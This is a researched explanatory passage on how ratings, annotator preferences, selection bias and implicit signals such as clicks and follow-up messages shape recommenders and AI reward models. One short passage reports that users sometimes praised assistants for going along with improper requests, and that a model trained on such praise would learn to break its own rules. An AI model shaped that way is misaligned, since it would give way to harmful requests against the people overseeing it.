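A small difference in how customers rate two groups of workers can have large effects if a company uses the ratings to set pay. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun and two colleagues studied a home-repair platform in the United States and Canada. Rice Business' *Thumbs Up* reports that customers gave white workers an average of 4.79 stars and non-white workers 4.72 across 100,759 jobs. White workers got top marks 86.9 per cent of the time and non-white workers 83.4 per cent, according to Rotman Insights Hub's *When star ratings turn sour*. Workers with lower averages received a smaller share of the revenue from later jobs. The researchers estimated that non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned.

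The platform then replaced stars with thumbs without advance notice. The racial gap in top ratings almost disappeared, and among workers who joined afterwards there was no racial difference in earnings for the same job.

Because the switch was sudden, workers' performance probably didn't change at the same moment. But a coarse scale would also hide a small real difference in performance, so the platform's data alone can't show that the original gap came from bias. The researchers therefore ran online experiments in which people rated identical work by white and non-white workers. Participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality gave non-white workers lower ratings on the five-star scale, but this tendency was weaker with thumbs.

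*A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* argues that thumbs make people consider whether the work was good, while stars make them consider how good it was, which leaves more room for prejudice. One of its experiments supports this. Among people with stronger biases who used five stars, those told to focus only on whether the work was good or bad rated non-white workers more favourably than those not given this instruction.

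Part of the improvement may also come from where the cutoff for each rating falls. Suppose customers feel satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 100, and give five stars above 80 or a thumbs-up above 40. If prejudice lowers a customer's satisfaction by two points, a worker loses the fifth star on jobs that would have scored between 80 and 82, and loses the thumbs-up on jobs that would have scored between 40 and 42. Most repairs go well, so many jobs might fall between 80 and 82 and hardly any between 40 and 42. The gap would then nearly vanish with thumbs ratings, even though customers were as prejudiced as before.

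If that is right, a coarse scale is fairer only when few cases are close to its dividing line. It might do little for a service whose customers are often unsure whether the work was acceptable. All the workers in the study were men, and the researchers call for replication. When the platform switched to thumbs, it also began asking customers whether they would use the contractor again, so the new wording may have contributed to the result.

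Kluver's estimates suggested that a scale with about six points carries nearly twice as much information as thumbs. On this platform, though, about 85 per cent of ratings were already five stars, so thumbs would lose little detail, and some of that detail reflected the worker's race. Botelho and colleagues suggest that a company needing more detail could ask several yes-or-no questions, each about a clearly defined part of the job.

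### What a comparison cancels

Pairwise comparisons solve the problem of harsh raters without any need to estimate how harsh each one is. Suppose that an annotator's opinion of a reply y is its merit, s(y), plus a personal offset b, which is positive for generous annotators and negative for harsh ones. When she compares replies A and B, the offset drops out:

(s(A) + b) − (s(B) + b) = s(A) − s(B)

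The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference in merit between the two replies. If A has a merit of 2 and B a merit of 1, a generous annotator and a harsh one each have a 73 per cent chance of choosing A. Rating inflation also cancels out, as long as the annotator judges both replies at the same time.

Differences in slope don't cancel. If the annotator's opinion is a × s(y) + b, the gap becomes a × (s(A) − s(B)). With the merits above, an annotator with a slope of 3 chooses A 95 per cent of the time, and one with a slope of 0.3 only 57 per cent. Both still choose the better reply more often than not, so slope affects how informative a label is more than which reply it favours. In this model a shallow slope looks the same as noise, because an annotator who cares little about the difference would produce the same data as one who clicks carelessly.

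Asking annotators how strongly they prefer a reply raises some of the same calibration problems as star ratings. One person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", so a developer may need to learn each annotator's thresholds.

A taste for some feature of the replies is more serious. Suppose the annotator likes long replies, and that each extra word adds c to her opinion. With L for length in words, the gap is now:

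s(A) − s(B) + c × (L(A) − L(B))

The length term vanishes only if the replies are equally long. Suppose A is better by 0.5, but B is 300 words longer and the annotator's taste for length adds 0.3 per 100 words. Length then gives B an advantage of 0.9, which leaves B ahead by 0.4, and she has a 60 per cent chance of choosing it. Opposite tastes may roughly balance over many labels, but the reward model will learn any taste that most annotators share.

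Such tastes are especially likely to sway a comparison when the two replies are almost equally good. The prejudice in the repair example mattered only for jobs near a dividing line. A choice between two close replies is always near such a line, so a slight preference for bullet points can decide it.

### Length, formatting and confidence

Research from 2023 and 2024 found such preferences in annotators, in public votes and in language models that act as judges. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked paid annotators to look for faults in replies of varying assertiveness. The annotators tended to miss factual errors when the reply was assertive. Missing errors is worse than preferring long answers, because a user might reasonably want more detail but nobody benefits from overlooking a mistake.

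Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how much of the benefit of RLHF came from length. Replacing the reward model with a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement over the starting model. However, a language model judged the responses, and such judges also tend to favor longer ones.

The best-known evidence from public votes comes from Chatbot Arena, which ranks AI models with the Bradley-Terry formula. In August 2024 its researchers introduced a version that also accounts for differences in style between the two replies in each vote, namely their length and their number of headings, lists and bold passages. The software estimates the effect of each feature together with the models' scores, so the adjusted scores show roughly how the models would compare if their replies had the same style.

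Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249. The next largest was 0.031, for lists. If two models were otherwise equal, a reply one standard deviation longer relative to its rival would win about 56 per cent of the votes. After the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a language model compares replies, uses a similar correction. Its developers asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer the same questions concisely, normally and at length. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against a fixed opponent ranged from 22.9 per cent for the concise replies to 64.3 per cent for the long ones. Adjusting for length narrowed the range to between 41.9 and 51.6 per cent.

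Developers can make the same kind of correction when they train a reward model. A 2024 method called ODIN has the reward model produce two scores, one that tracks length and one meant to capture everything else, and discards the length score before training the assistant.

These methods can't separate a taste for length from a good reason to prefer the longer reply. If a model writes more because it explains its steps, some of the votes it wins are for the explanation, and the adjustment may discount those votes too. The methods also correct only for features that somebody thought to measure, so an adjustment based on word and heading counts doesn't correct for a confident tone or a compliment to the user.

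A developer could measure annotators' tastes more directly by asking them to compare a reply with an edited version, either padded without adding information or made to sound more confident about the same facts. The edited version is no better than the original and may be slightly worse, so annotators who consistently prefer it would be showing a taste for length or confidence.

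## Who rates, and what goes unrated

Netflix's contest data had ratings for little more than 1 per cent of the possible pairs of customers and films, and the recommender had to learn customers' tastes from those. Even reliable, well-calibrated ratings can produce poor recommendations, because people don't choose at random what to rate. Selection bias is the error that results when the ratings a system receives differ systematically from those people would have given to the items they left unrated.

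The bias can come from who rates. If most raters on a film site are young men, its average scores will mainly reflect young men's tastes. The bias can also come from what each person rates, as when a viewer rates the films she loves and ignores the rest. Recruiting a wider range of raters would make the site more representative, but it wouldn't reveal what this viewer thinks of the films she ignores.

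Whether gaps in the table do harm depends on why the ratings are missing. Ratings are missing at random if, given the ratings the system already has, the chance that one is missing doesn't depend on what it would have been. Suppose a site asks people to rate a horror film only if they have given high ratings to other horror films. This leaves many gaps, but the system can allow for them because it has the ratings that caused them. If people instead switch off films they dislike without rating them, those ratings are missing not at random, because they are missing as a result of being low. Ordinary matrix factorisation learns only from the filled cells, so it in effect assumes that the rest are missing at random.

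### Songs that listeners didn't choose

Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, tested that assumption on LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service. Listeners could give the current song one to five stars, and their ratings influenced what the service played next. In 2006 the researchers asked volunteers to each rate ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000, and provided a 30-second clip of each. They compared these ratings with the ones that 5,400 of the volunteers had already given in normal use.

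High ratings were far more common among the songs people had chosen to rate. From the two sets, the researchers estimated how likely a listener was to have rated a song, depending on how many stars he or she would give it:

| Stars the listener would give | Chance of having rated the song |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 22.5% |

A song that a listener would give five stars was about 16 times as likely to have a rating as one they would give one star. The short clips don't seem to have made people harsher, since in about 1,700 cases a listener had rated the same song with and without a clip, and the two ratings mostly agreed.

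About 65 per cent of listeners said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. Some 94 per cent said they "very often" rated songs they loved, compared with 78 per cent for songs they hated and 37 per cent for songs they felt neutral about. One-star ratings were therefore more likely missing because people seldom heard songs they hated, having taught LaunchCast to avoid them, than because they chose not to rate them. If so, the recommender caused much of the selection in which songs got rated.

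Ignoring the selection made predictions much worse. A model trained on the ratings people had chosen to give was off by 1.21 stars on average when it predicted ratings of the random songs. A version that accounted for the selection, using the chances in the table, was off by 0.71 stars.

The usual way of testing recommenders would have hidden this, because the test ratings are also ones that people chose to give. The Netflix Prize, for example, measured how well teams could predict ratings of films that customers had picked and chosen to rate. Its results showed little about how well the teams could predict customers' opinions of the films they had avoided.

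### J-shaped reviews

Product reviews often form a J when plotted by number of stars, with a small peak at one star, few ratings in the middle and a tall peak at five. YouTube's 2009 graph had much the same shape. On Amazon in 2005, between 72 and 78 per cent of ratings for books, DVDs and videos were four or five stars. When everyone in an experiment reviewed the same music CD, only 3 per cent gave it five stars and 7 per cent gave it one, whereas the CD's ratings on Amazon formed a J.

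Two kinds of selection probably combine to produce this shape. People mostly buy things they expect to like, which removes many low ratings. Among buyers, those who loved or hated the product are more likely to review it, which removes many middling ratings. The first kind of selection may not mislead shoppers much, since someone considering a jazz album wants to know what other jazz fans thought of it. But if only people with strong feelings write reviews, she can't tell how many buyers found the album merely pleasant.

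Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, looked for this pattern in more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. On a five-star scale, they call a platform's reviews polar if ones and fives make up more than 40 per cent, the share they would have if all five ratings were equally common. More than two-thirds of the platforms met that definition. MovieLens, Netflix and the beer site RateBeer did not, with less than 30 per cent of their reviews at the extremes.

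The number of reviews per person explained 39 per cent of the variation between platforms. Someone who reviews nearly every beer she drinks will include plenty of average ones, whereas someone who writes one review a year is probably prompted by an unusually good or bad experience. The pattern also held among people reviewing the same restaurants on Yelp, where infrequent reviewers gave one or five stars in 57 per cent of their ratings, compared with 36 per cent for frequent reviewers.

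The researchers advise platforms to give frequent reviewers more weight, according to Columbia Business School, where Netzer teaches. This should reduce the bias that arises when people review only some of their experiences. But it may increase the bias from who writes reviews, because people who review every meal are a small group and may have unusual tastes. A platform could instead ask more customers for reviews. Karaman (2020), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, found that such requests made reviews less extreme and more representative.

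### Weighting the ratings that arrive

If a platform knows how likely each rating was to arrive, it can correct the average by giving more weight to the unlikely ones. Suppose 200 people watch a film:

| | Viewers who would give 5 stars | Viewers who would give 3 stars |
|---|---|---|
| Number of viewers | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that each one rates | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Ratings received | 40 | 5 |
| Viewers each rating stands for | 2.5 | 20 |

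The 45 ratings have a mean of 4.78, but the mean opinion of all 200 viewers is 4.0. The correction divides each rating r by its propensity p, the probability that the platform would receive it:

weighted mean = Σ (r / p) ÷ Σ (1 / p)

The 40 five-star ratings then count as 100 viewers, and the 5 three-star ratings also count as 100, so the average is (500 + 300) / 200 = 4.0.

In *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues applied inverse-propensity weighting, a standard method in medical statistics and survey research, to recommenders. To show how badly unweighted tests can fail, they built two deliberately faulty recommenders and tested them on a partly simulated set of film ratings in which low ratings were the most likely to be missing. One recommender predicted five stars for some films that people would give one star, and the other predicted five stars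 for the same number of films that people would give four. The recommender that promoted one-star films had the larger true average error, 0.102 stars against 0.026. On the visible ratings, however, its error was only 0.011, against 0.173 for the other, because people had rated so few of the films it got wrong. Weighting the visible ratings recovered the true errors.

Matrix factorisation can also be trained with the same weights, so that errors on the rarer kinds of rating count for more. On the Yahoo songs, this cut the average squared error for randomly chosen songs from 1.891 to 0.989.

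In practice, a platform rarely knows the propensities and can't work them out from the ratings alone. The platform would get the same 45 ratings if 178 of the 200 viewers would give the film five stars, 22 would give it three, and everyone had a 22.5 per cent chance of rating it. The true mean would then be 4.78, but the weights in the table would give an estimate of 4.0.

Schnabel and colleagues solved this for the songs by setting aside 5 per cent of the random ratings, about 2,700, to estimate how the chance of rating depended on the number of stars. In a second test, 290 people shopped for coats in a mock online store. With no such sample for the coats, they estimated the chance of rating from facts such as the shopper's age and whether the store had promoted the coat. The squared error fell by only 9 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for the songs, though the two tests differed in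 other ways.

Estimates of this second kind miss any influence that the platform didn't record, such as a friend's recommendation. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) shows that weighting stays biased when these unrecorded influences affect who rates. Using a few random ratings only to tune the method doesn't fully remove the bias, so its method also uses them in training. Rough weights can still be better than none, and in Schnabel and colleagues' simulations, even poorly estimated weights never did worse than no weights.

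Small propensities also make the result unstable. Each three-star rating in the example stands for 20 viewers, so the weighted mean would be 4.25 if three of them arrived instead of five, and 3.83 if seven arrived. If the propensity is zero, the method fails completely. If the three-star viewers never rated, every rating would be a five, and there would be no three-star ratings to give extra weight to. The method also fails for films that a recommender never shows to a certain kind of viewer, which can be avoided by sometimes suggesting titles at random.

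### Asking a random sample

A platform can survey users it chooses instead of correcting the ratings that happen to arrive. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up were using such surveys about individual posts. A model then predicts how everyone else would answer.

The predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and people's actual answers, so the model explained about 4 per cent of the variation in those answers. Some of the remaining variation is noise that no model could predict.

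A weak prediction can still help when there are many posts to choose from. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.2, the top tenth of posts by prediction would get answers about 0.35 standard deviations above average. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent.

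Several platforms found that the same model worked better for some users or subjects than others, for example better for cats than for politics, or the reverse. They may need to collect extra survey answers where it does badly. The sample also isn't fully random, because many people ignore surveys. YouTube has described training its model on "the responses we do get". A survey about posts in a feed also misses the posts that the ranking kept out of the feed.

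### Buttons that few people press

Most feeds have controls such as "see less like this" or a way to mute a word. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms, no more than a few per cent of users use any control other than the follow button. One platform increased participation up to tenfold with measures such as prompts and more visible buttons.

Many people evidently accept whatever setting they find, so their silence does not mean they are content with the feed, and it is weak evidence of what they would prefer. When Meta let people choose to hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72 per cent did so. When it hid the number by default, 35 per cent left it hidden.

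People are also much more willing to praise than to complain. Facebook found in 2022 that its users gave about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones. Yet when it added a prediction of dislikes to its ranking, based on signals such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, the posts people saw scored 3.3 per cent higher in "worth your time" surveys, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 per cent.

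A rare signal can be this useful because a popular post reaches many people. If a million users see a post and one in 10,000 clicks the X, the platform has 100 complaints, which it can compare with the number for other posts. That is enough to identify a bad post, but the platform learns nothing about the tastes of the other 999,900 users.

Some people also report posts tactically, to harm a rival or promote a cause, sometimes in organised groups. Platforms respond by capping the influence of reports or by scoring how trustworthy each reporter is. Facebook found that negative reactions from a diverse set of users were a good sign of low quality.

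### Which replies get a thumb

An assistant's developer can't pool complaints in this way, because usually only one person sees each reply. The developer has to generalise from the few replies that get rated to similar ones that don't, so it matters a great deal which replies people rate.

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, followed 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant for nine weeks. The developers gave a thumb to about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6 per cent, and 2 per cent of conversations contained at least one. Even if every thumb came from a different person, more than 170 developers rated nothing. The researchers attribute the low rate to a lack of motivation to interrupt work. Rates will differ in other products. Meta's hearts, for example, are rarer, at about 0.1 per cent of messages.

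Less is known about who these raters are. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, most of them recruited because they had given feedback. About 63 per cent were men, and more than three-quarters were aged 18 to 34. But the researchers recruited through social media, developer forums and a site for paid survey-takers, and had no matching sample of people who never rate, so these figures may reflect where they recruited more than who gives feedback.

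At Meta, mood and subject influenced which replies got a heart. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in conversations where people were bonding with the AI, asking for recommendations or getting help with personal writing. Users often gave one at the end of a chat as a warm goodbye. A correct answer about a tax form might be just as valuable to the person who asked, but few people would give it a heart.

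The reward model could not learn this, because its training data recorded only whether each reply had received a heart. The tax answer therefore got the same label as a reply that annoyed the user. The model also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people rarely react warmly to being refused. The team tried filtering out such examples with a safety classifier, but this barely helped, and they relied on a separate safety reward instead.

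A thumbs-down button would at least let a developer tell disapproval from silence. Without one, the developer has to estimate what silence means. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply propensities to signals such as clicks and copying. Their method sorts replies into four hidden groups to account for some replies being less likely than others to draw any reaction. They prove that its training objective is unbiased in theory and report better reward models on several benchmarks. But as with the 45 film ratings, more than one explanation may fit the same silence, and a developer would want some random ratings to check which is right.

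The direction of the bias also depends on how people give feedback. They tend to give hearts for pleasant moments, but their typed reactions are mostly about problems. In a sample of 223 chatbot conversations, *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) counted 101 cases of users commenting on or correcting a reply, of which 9 were positive. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) puts positive feedback at 1.25 per cent of user messages and explains that satisfied users often just leave. A developer who combined hearts with typed complaints would still have very little evidence about ordinary, adequate replies.

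The mix of rated conversations can also change over time, even if nobody behaves differently. Suppose 1,000 ratings a month include 600 about code that didn't run and 100 about personal advice. If a better model cuts the complaints about code to 150 and the number of other ratings stays the same, personal advice will rise from 10 to 18 per cent of all ratings.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that something like this may have happened to the thumbs data for Claude. Between late 2024 and late 2025, a growing share of rated conversations showed signs that the user was vulnerable. One possible reason is that Claude made fewer basic mistakes, so other conversations made up a larger share of those rated. Another is that people became more comfortable confiding in it. A shift towards personal topics can't be the whole explanation, because conversations that raised concerns also became more common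 within those topics. The researchers couldn't tell the remaining explanations apart, and they warn that rated conversations differ from Claude's general traffic.

### Annotators rate what they are given

Annotators judge every reply the developer assigns, including the dull ones and the refusals, which largely removes the bias that arises when people choose what to rate. A developer that wants 5 per cent of its labels to cover refusals can assign that share, but it can't control which replies users rate with thumbs. The assigned prompts may still differ from those of ordinary users, but the developer can fix this by drawing them at random from real conversations, if its privacy rules allow.

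The bias from who rates is probably worse. OpenAI chose about 40 contractors for InstructGPT partly because they agreed with its researchers, and anyone who applies for such work needs the time and language skills to do it. Han and colleagues cite the difference between annotators and everyday users as a reason to train on users' reactions. Weighting can correct for a group that is scarce among annotators, such as people over 70, if the developer hires a few of them and knows their share of the user base. It can't correct for a group with no annotators, because that group's propensity is zero.

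A developer could reduce both biases by asking users about a small random sample of replies, as social platforms do with posts. Some users would ignore the question, and those who answered might be more patient or more annoyed than the rest. But the sample would include the tax answers and the refusals, and comparing it with the thumbs would show which kinds of reply people tend to leave unrated. For the Yahoo songs, about 2,700 random ratings were enough to correct a model trained on more than 300,000 that listeners had chosen to give. Chat replies vary in more ways than songs do, so an assistant would probably need more random ratings.

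## What a click, a skip or a follow-up question shows

Most people never rate anything, but everyone who uses a product leaves a record of what they did. To learn from that record, a system has to infer preferences from actions. Suppose a woman picks a thriller from a streaming service's home page and watches it to the end. The service might conclude that she prefers the thriller to the other films on the page. That follows only if she saw those films, chose freely among them, and played the thriller because she wanted to watch it.

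Any of these assumptions can be false. She may have looked only at the top row, the film she wanted may have cost extra, or she may have put the thriller on for her husband. Hu and colleagues found similar problems when they built a recommender for a digital television service. For example, a viewer could miss a programme because her favourite was on at the same time. Households that watched a lot of television were no easier to predict than moderate viewers, possibly because several people with different tastes shared the set.

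Many televisions stayed on one channel for hours, perhaps while the owner slept. The researchers therefore gave less weight to programmes that followed without a change of channel. The third programme in a row counted half as much as it otherwise would, and the fifth only about 2 per cent as much. These discounts are guesses about when people stop paying attention, because a set-top box can't record attention.

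### Treating repeated use as confidence

The method that Hu and colleagues developed gives every programme a preference of 1 if the viewer watched any of it and 0 if not. It then attaches a confidence to each of these guesses:

confidence = 1 + α × r

Here r is the number of times the viewer watched the programme in full, and α sets how quickly confidence grows. A value of 40 worked well:

| What the viewer did | r | Preference | Confidence |
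|---|---|---|---|
| Never watched it | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Watched 70 per cent of it | 0.7 | 1 | 29 |
| Watched it once | 1 | 1 | 41 |
| Watched it twice | 2 | 1 | 81 |

As in ordinary matrix factorisation, the software looks for lists of numbers that make its errors small, but it multiplies each squared error by the confidence. Suppose it predicts 0.5 for two programmes. If the viewer watched one twice and never watched the other, the first error adds 81 × 0.25 = 20.25 to the total and the second adds only 0.25. The software can therefore give a high score to a programme she hasn't watched without much penalty, which it has to do to recommend anything new.

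The method treats r as evidence of whether she likes the programme at all, because it is a poor measure of how much she likes it. She may watch her favourite film once and a passable series every week. To test this, the researchers took four weeks of data from about 300,000 set-top boxes and predicted which new programmes each household would watch the following week. They ranked all the programmes for each household and measured how far down the list the ones it watched appeared. The average was 8.6 per cent of the way down, compared with 10.5 per cent when they left out the confidence weights and 13.4 per cent when they treated r itself as the strength of preference. A random ranking would have averaged 50 per cent.

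More use doesn't always mean more certainty, because people can tire of a song, as Deezer's listeners did. The television test also measured what people watched next, so a programme they switched on and disliked could still count as a success.

### Ranking used items above unused ones

The other standard method, Bayesian personalised ranking, dates from 2009 and learns from pairs of items. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, identify a problem with labelling every unused item 0. The system later has to rank those same items, and a model that fitted its training data perfectly would predict 0 for all of them. Their method requires only that each item a person has used score higher than each item that person hasn't.

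Suppose a member has watched *Alien* and *Titanic* but not *Jaws* or *Grease*. The method assumes that she prefers each film she has watched to each one she hasn't, which gives four comparisons. It assumes nothing about how she ranks *Alien* against *Titanic*, or *Jaws* against *Grease*.

The method uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn scores into probabilities, but gives each member her own scores. If *Alien* scores 2 for this member and *Jaws* scores 0.5, the formula gives an 82 per cent chance that she prefers *Alien*, and training adjusts the scores to raise that chance.

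There are soon too many comparisons to go through one by one. One test dataset came from an online shop with 10,000 customers, 4,000 products and about 43 purchases per customer, which gives roughly 170,000 comparisons per customer. The software therefore draws them at random. Rendle and colleagues got better rankings than with confidence weighting on both the shop's data and a sample from Netflix, where their method did about as well with eight numbers per film as confidence weighting did with 128. But they had reduced the Netflix data to whether a customer had rated a film, so there were no repeated viewings for confidence weighting to use.

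Some of the assumed comparisons will be wrong. The member may never have heard of *Jaws*, and it might become her favourite film. Such mistakes probably do little harm if they differ from one member to the next. They do more harm if the service has promoted *Alien* to everybody and hidden *Jaws*, because then nearly all the comparisons between the two will favour *Alien*. Neither method accounts for which films were on the screen when the member chose.

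### Where people look and where they click

A system can draw better conclusions if it knows what people looked at. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked students' eyes as they searched Google. They asked 34 students to find the answers to ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is, and got usable eye recordings from 29 students.

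The students looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked on the first far more. They mostly read from the top down. Before clicking on the third result, they had looked at the second 83 per cent of the time and the first 74 per cent. They looked at the result just below the one they clicked only about half the time. So someone who clicks on the third result has probably seen the first two and passed them over, but may never have seen the fifth.

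The first result might get more clicks because it is the best. To test this, the researchers ran a second round in which they reversed the order of Google's results for some participants, none of whom suspected anything. The average position of a click moved from 2.66 to 4.03. It would have stayed at 2.66 if people had cared only about position, and moved to about 8.3 if they had picked the same results wherever these appeared on a page of ten. People evidently noticed that the top results had become worse, but the order still strongly influenced them. The exact figures are uncertain because usable recordings came from only five people who saw reversed results and six who saw the normal ones.

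A result's rank influenced clicks partly because people did not look far down the page. They also trusted Google, and clicked on highly ranked results even when they had looked at more relevant ones. When the whole list was poor, people clicked on less relevant pages, so a click may show only that the alternatives looked worse.

For these reasons, Joachims and colleagues advise against reading a click as an absolute judgement that a page is relevant, but they found it useful as a relative one. If a student skips the first two results and clicks on the third, despite the tendency to favour higher positions and trust the ranking, her click is good evidence that the third result looked better than the two above it. Such preferences were reasonably accurate on average when compared with those of human judges who had seen the results in random order. No method could have matched every judge, because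 two judges who both had a preference agreed only 89.5 per cent of the time.

This way of reading clicks can show that users preferred a lower result to a higher one but never the reverse, because a click on the first result could be due to its position. To get evidence in both directions, a search engine would have to swap results at random now and then.

### From clicks to viewing time

A person clicks before seeing the page or the video, so the click can only reflect how promising the link looked. Suppose YouTube shows each of two videos to 1,000 people. The first has a sensational title, and 100 people click on it but leave after 20 seconds on average. Only 50 people click on the second, but they stay for four minutes on average. The first video gets twice as many clicks, but people spend a total of 200 minutes watching the second and only about 33 watching the first.

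In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Cunningham and colleagues relay the company's account that clicks fell in the short run but retention rose in the long run. A two-week test that counted clicks would have rejected the change. Higher retention shows that people came back, but it doesn't show whether the videos did them any good.

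Evidence on reading time is less consistent. Joachims and colleagues cite one study in which it indicated interest in news stories and another in which it helped predict the relevance of web pages. But they also cite a study of search by Kelly and Belkin, in which reading time varied so much between people and tasks that it did not indicate whether a document was relevant. Time spent is a better signal when people want the experience itself than when they want a fact, because someone reading the news for pleasure will probably stay as long as an article is interesting, while someone looking up a train time will leave as soon as she finds it.

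An item's length also distorts the signal from reading time. Two minutes is a long time to spend on a 200-word news item but a short time to spend on a 3,000-word essay. A system can partly correct for this by comparing each visit with how long people usually spend on items of that length, and with the reader's usual reading speed.

Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up had tried to work out which actions best predict that a user will keep coming back. They generally found longer, more effortful and more deliberate actions more valuable, such as a long comment rather than a short one, a repost with added text rather than one without, and bookmarking a post or following its author. These are practitioners' impressions, but the pattern makes sense, because people can click by accident or out of idle curiosity, while few would write a long comment for either reason.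 The drawback is that such actions are much rarer than clicks.

Explicit feedback may follow the same pattern. Han and colleagues compared people's feedback on their first day with Meta's assistant with whether they were still using it in the second week. When the share of replies that got a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8 per cent higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5 per cent higher. A heart requires holding a finger on the message, but it also expresses more warmth than a thumbs-up, so effort may not explain the difference.

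### What people do after a reply

Someone who asks an assistant a question normally sees a single reply, so there are no visible alternatives that she could have passed over. She may be comparing the reply with what she hoped for, or with what another assistant told her. Her next action still contains evidence, but each action has several possible explanations:

| What the user does | Obvious inference | Other explanations |
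|---|---|---|
| Rephrases the question | The reply missed the point | She worked out what she wanted only after reading it |
| Corrects the assistant | The reply was wrong | She is mistaken, or is adding a new requirement |
| Thanks it | The reply helped | She is being polite |
| Copies the reply | She is going to use it | She wants to check it elsewhere |
| Edits the text | The changes mark its faults | She is adding facts that only she knew |
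| Keeps suggested code | The code works | She hasn't run it yet |
| Deletes suggested code | The code was bad | She changed her plan |
| Leaves | The matter is settled | She gave up |

People often try several search queries in a row, much as users of an assistant rephrase a prompt. *Evaluating the accuracy of implicit feedback from clicks and query reformulations*, a later article by the eye-tracking researchers, found that relative preferences inferred from clicks are also accurate when they compare results from different queries in such a series. A rephrased prompt produces a second reply to roughly the same request. If the user then moves on, the developer has some reason to think the second reply was better than the first.

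Unlike clicks, follow-up messages often explain what was wrong. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, researchers at Meta used a language model to sort user messages from WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27 per cent of the messages were retries in which the user refined the request or commented on the reply. Another 5 per cent repeated the request without adding anything. After the fifth turn, retries with feedback made up 83 per cent of user messages.

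Such counts depend on how well a model can recognise feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user turn in 109 conversations by hand and then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, do the same. The model found only 36 per cent of the turns that contained feedback, and 39 per cent of the turns it flagged contained none. Meta used a larger model, which may have done better. The hand labels do confirm that feedback is common, since it appeared in more than half of the later turns.

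Praise was rare. Liu and colleagues found that prompts leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In the examples they read, users praised the assistant for not refusing an improper request, or encouraged it to go further. A model trained to repeat whatever earned praise would learn from these conversations to break its own rules.

### Training on follow-up messages

A developer can use a complaint simply as a mark against the reply, or can use its content to write a better one. Liu and colleagues tried both. Rewarding praised replies and penalising criticised ones with KTO, the method for learning from single thumbs, gave mixed results. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new replies, either from scratch or with the user's complaint in view, and trained smaller models on them. These are the scores for one such model, Vicuna-7B, with data from WildChat:

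| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New replies to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New replies to prompts that had led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Replies revised in light of the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaints improved the model's results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people, but worsened them on WildBench, which consists of longer requests from real users. The researchers suggest that WildBench prompts already spell out what the user wants. A model that has learned to anticipate unspoken wishes may follow such instructions less closely.

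Meta's researchers had more success with a similar method. They had a Llama model revise its replies in response to users' comments, then trained it to prefer the revision to the original. An AI judge given each user's history preferred the trained model's replies to ChatGPT's original ones in 52.0 per cent of cases. The figure was 46.3 per cent when the revisions ignored the comments, and 32.5 per cent before training. On AlpacaEval, where the judge has no information about the user, the comments made almost no difference (35.2 per cent with them, 34.7 per cent without), so they seem to have been useful mostly for learning what particular users like.

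The gains also depended on filtering. The researchers discarded any revision that a separate reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. The gains on the two kinds of test were 2.5 and 3.3 points without filtering, and 23.4 and 17.7 points with it. An existing reward model's scores therefore strongly influenced which users' comments were used. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* also reports better scores on mathematics and science questions, but the users in that experiment were simulated. They pointed out errors that human annotators had already found, whereas real users sometimes object to correct steps.

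Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without revisions and reward models altogether. Their method goes back over the original reply and asks how likely the model would have been to write each word if it had already seen the user's next message:

adjustment for a word = log [P(word, knowing the next message) / P(word)]

In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, and complains when the model answers yes but adds a sentence. If knowing about the complaint lowers the probability of the first extra word from 0.6 to 0.1, the adjustment is −1.8, and training makes that word less likely. If it raises the probability of "yes" from 0.7 to 0.8, the adjustment is +0.13, and training slightly reinforces "yes". The complaint therefore mainly affects the part of the reply that caused it.

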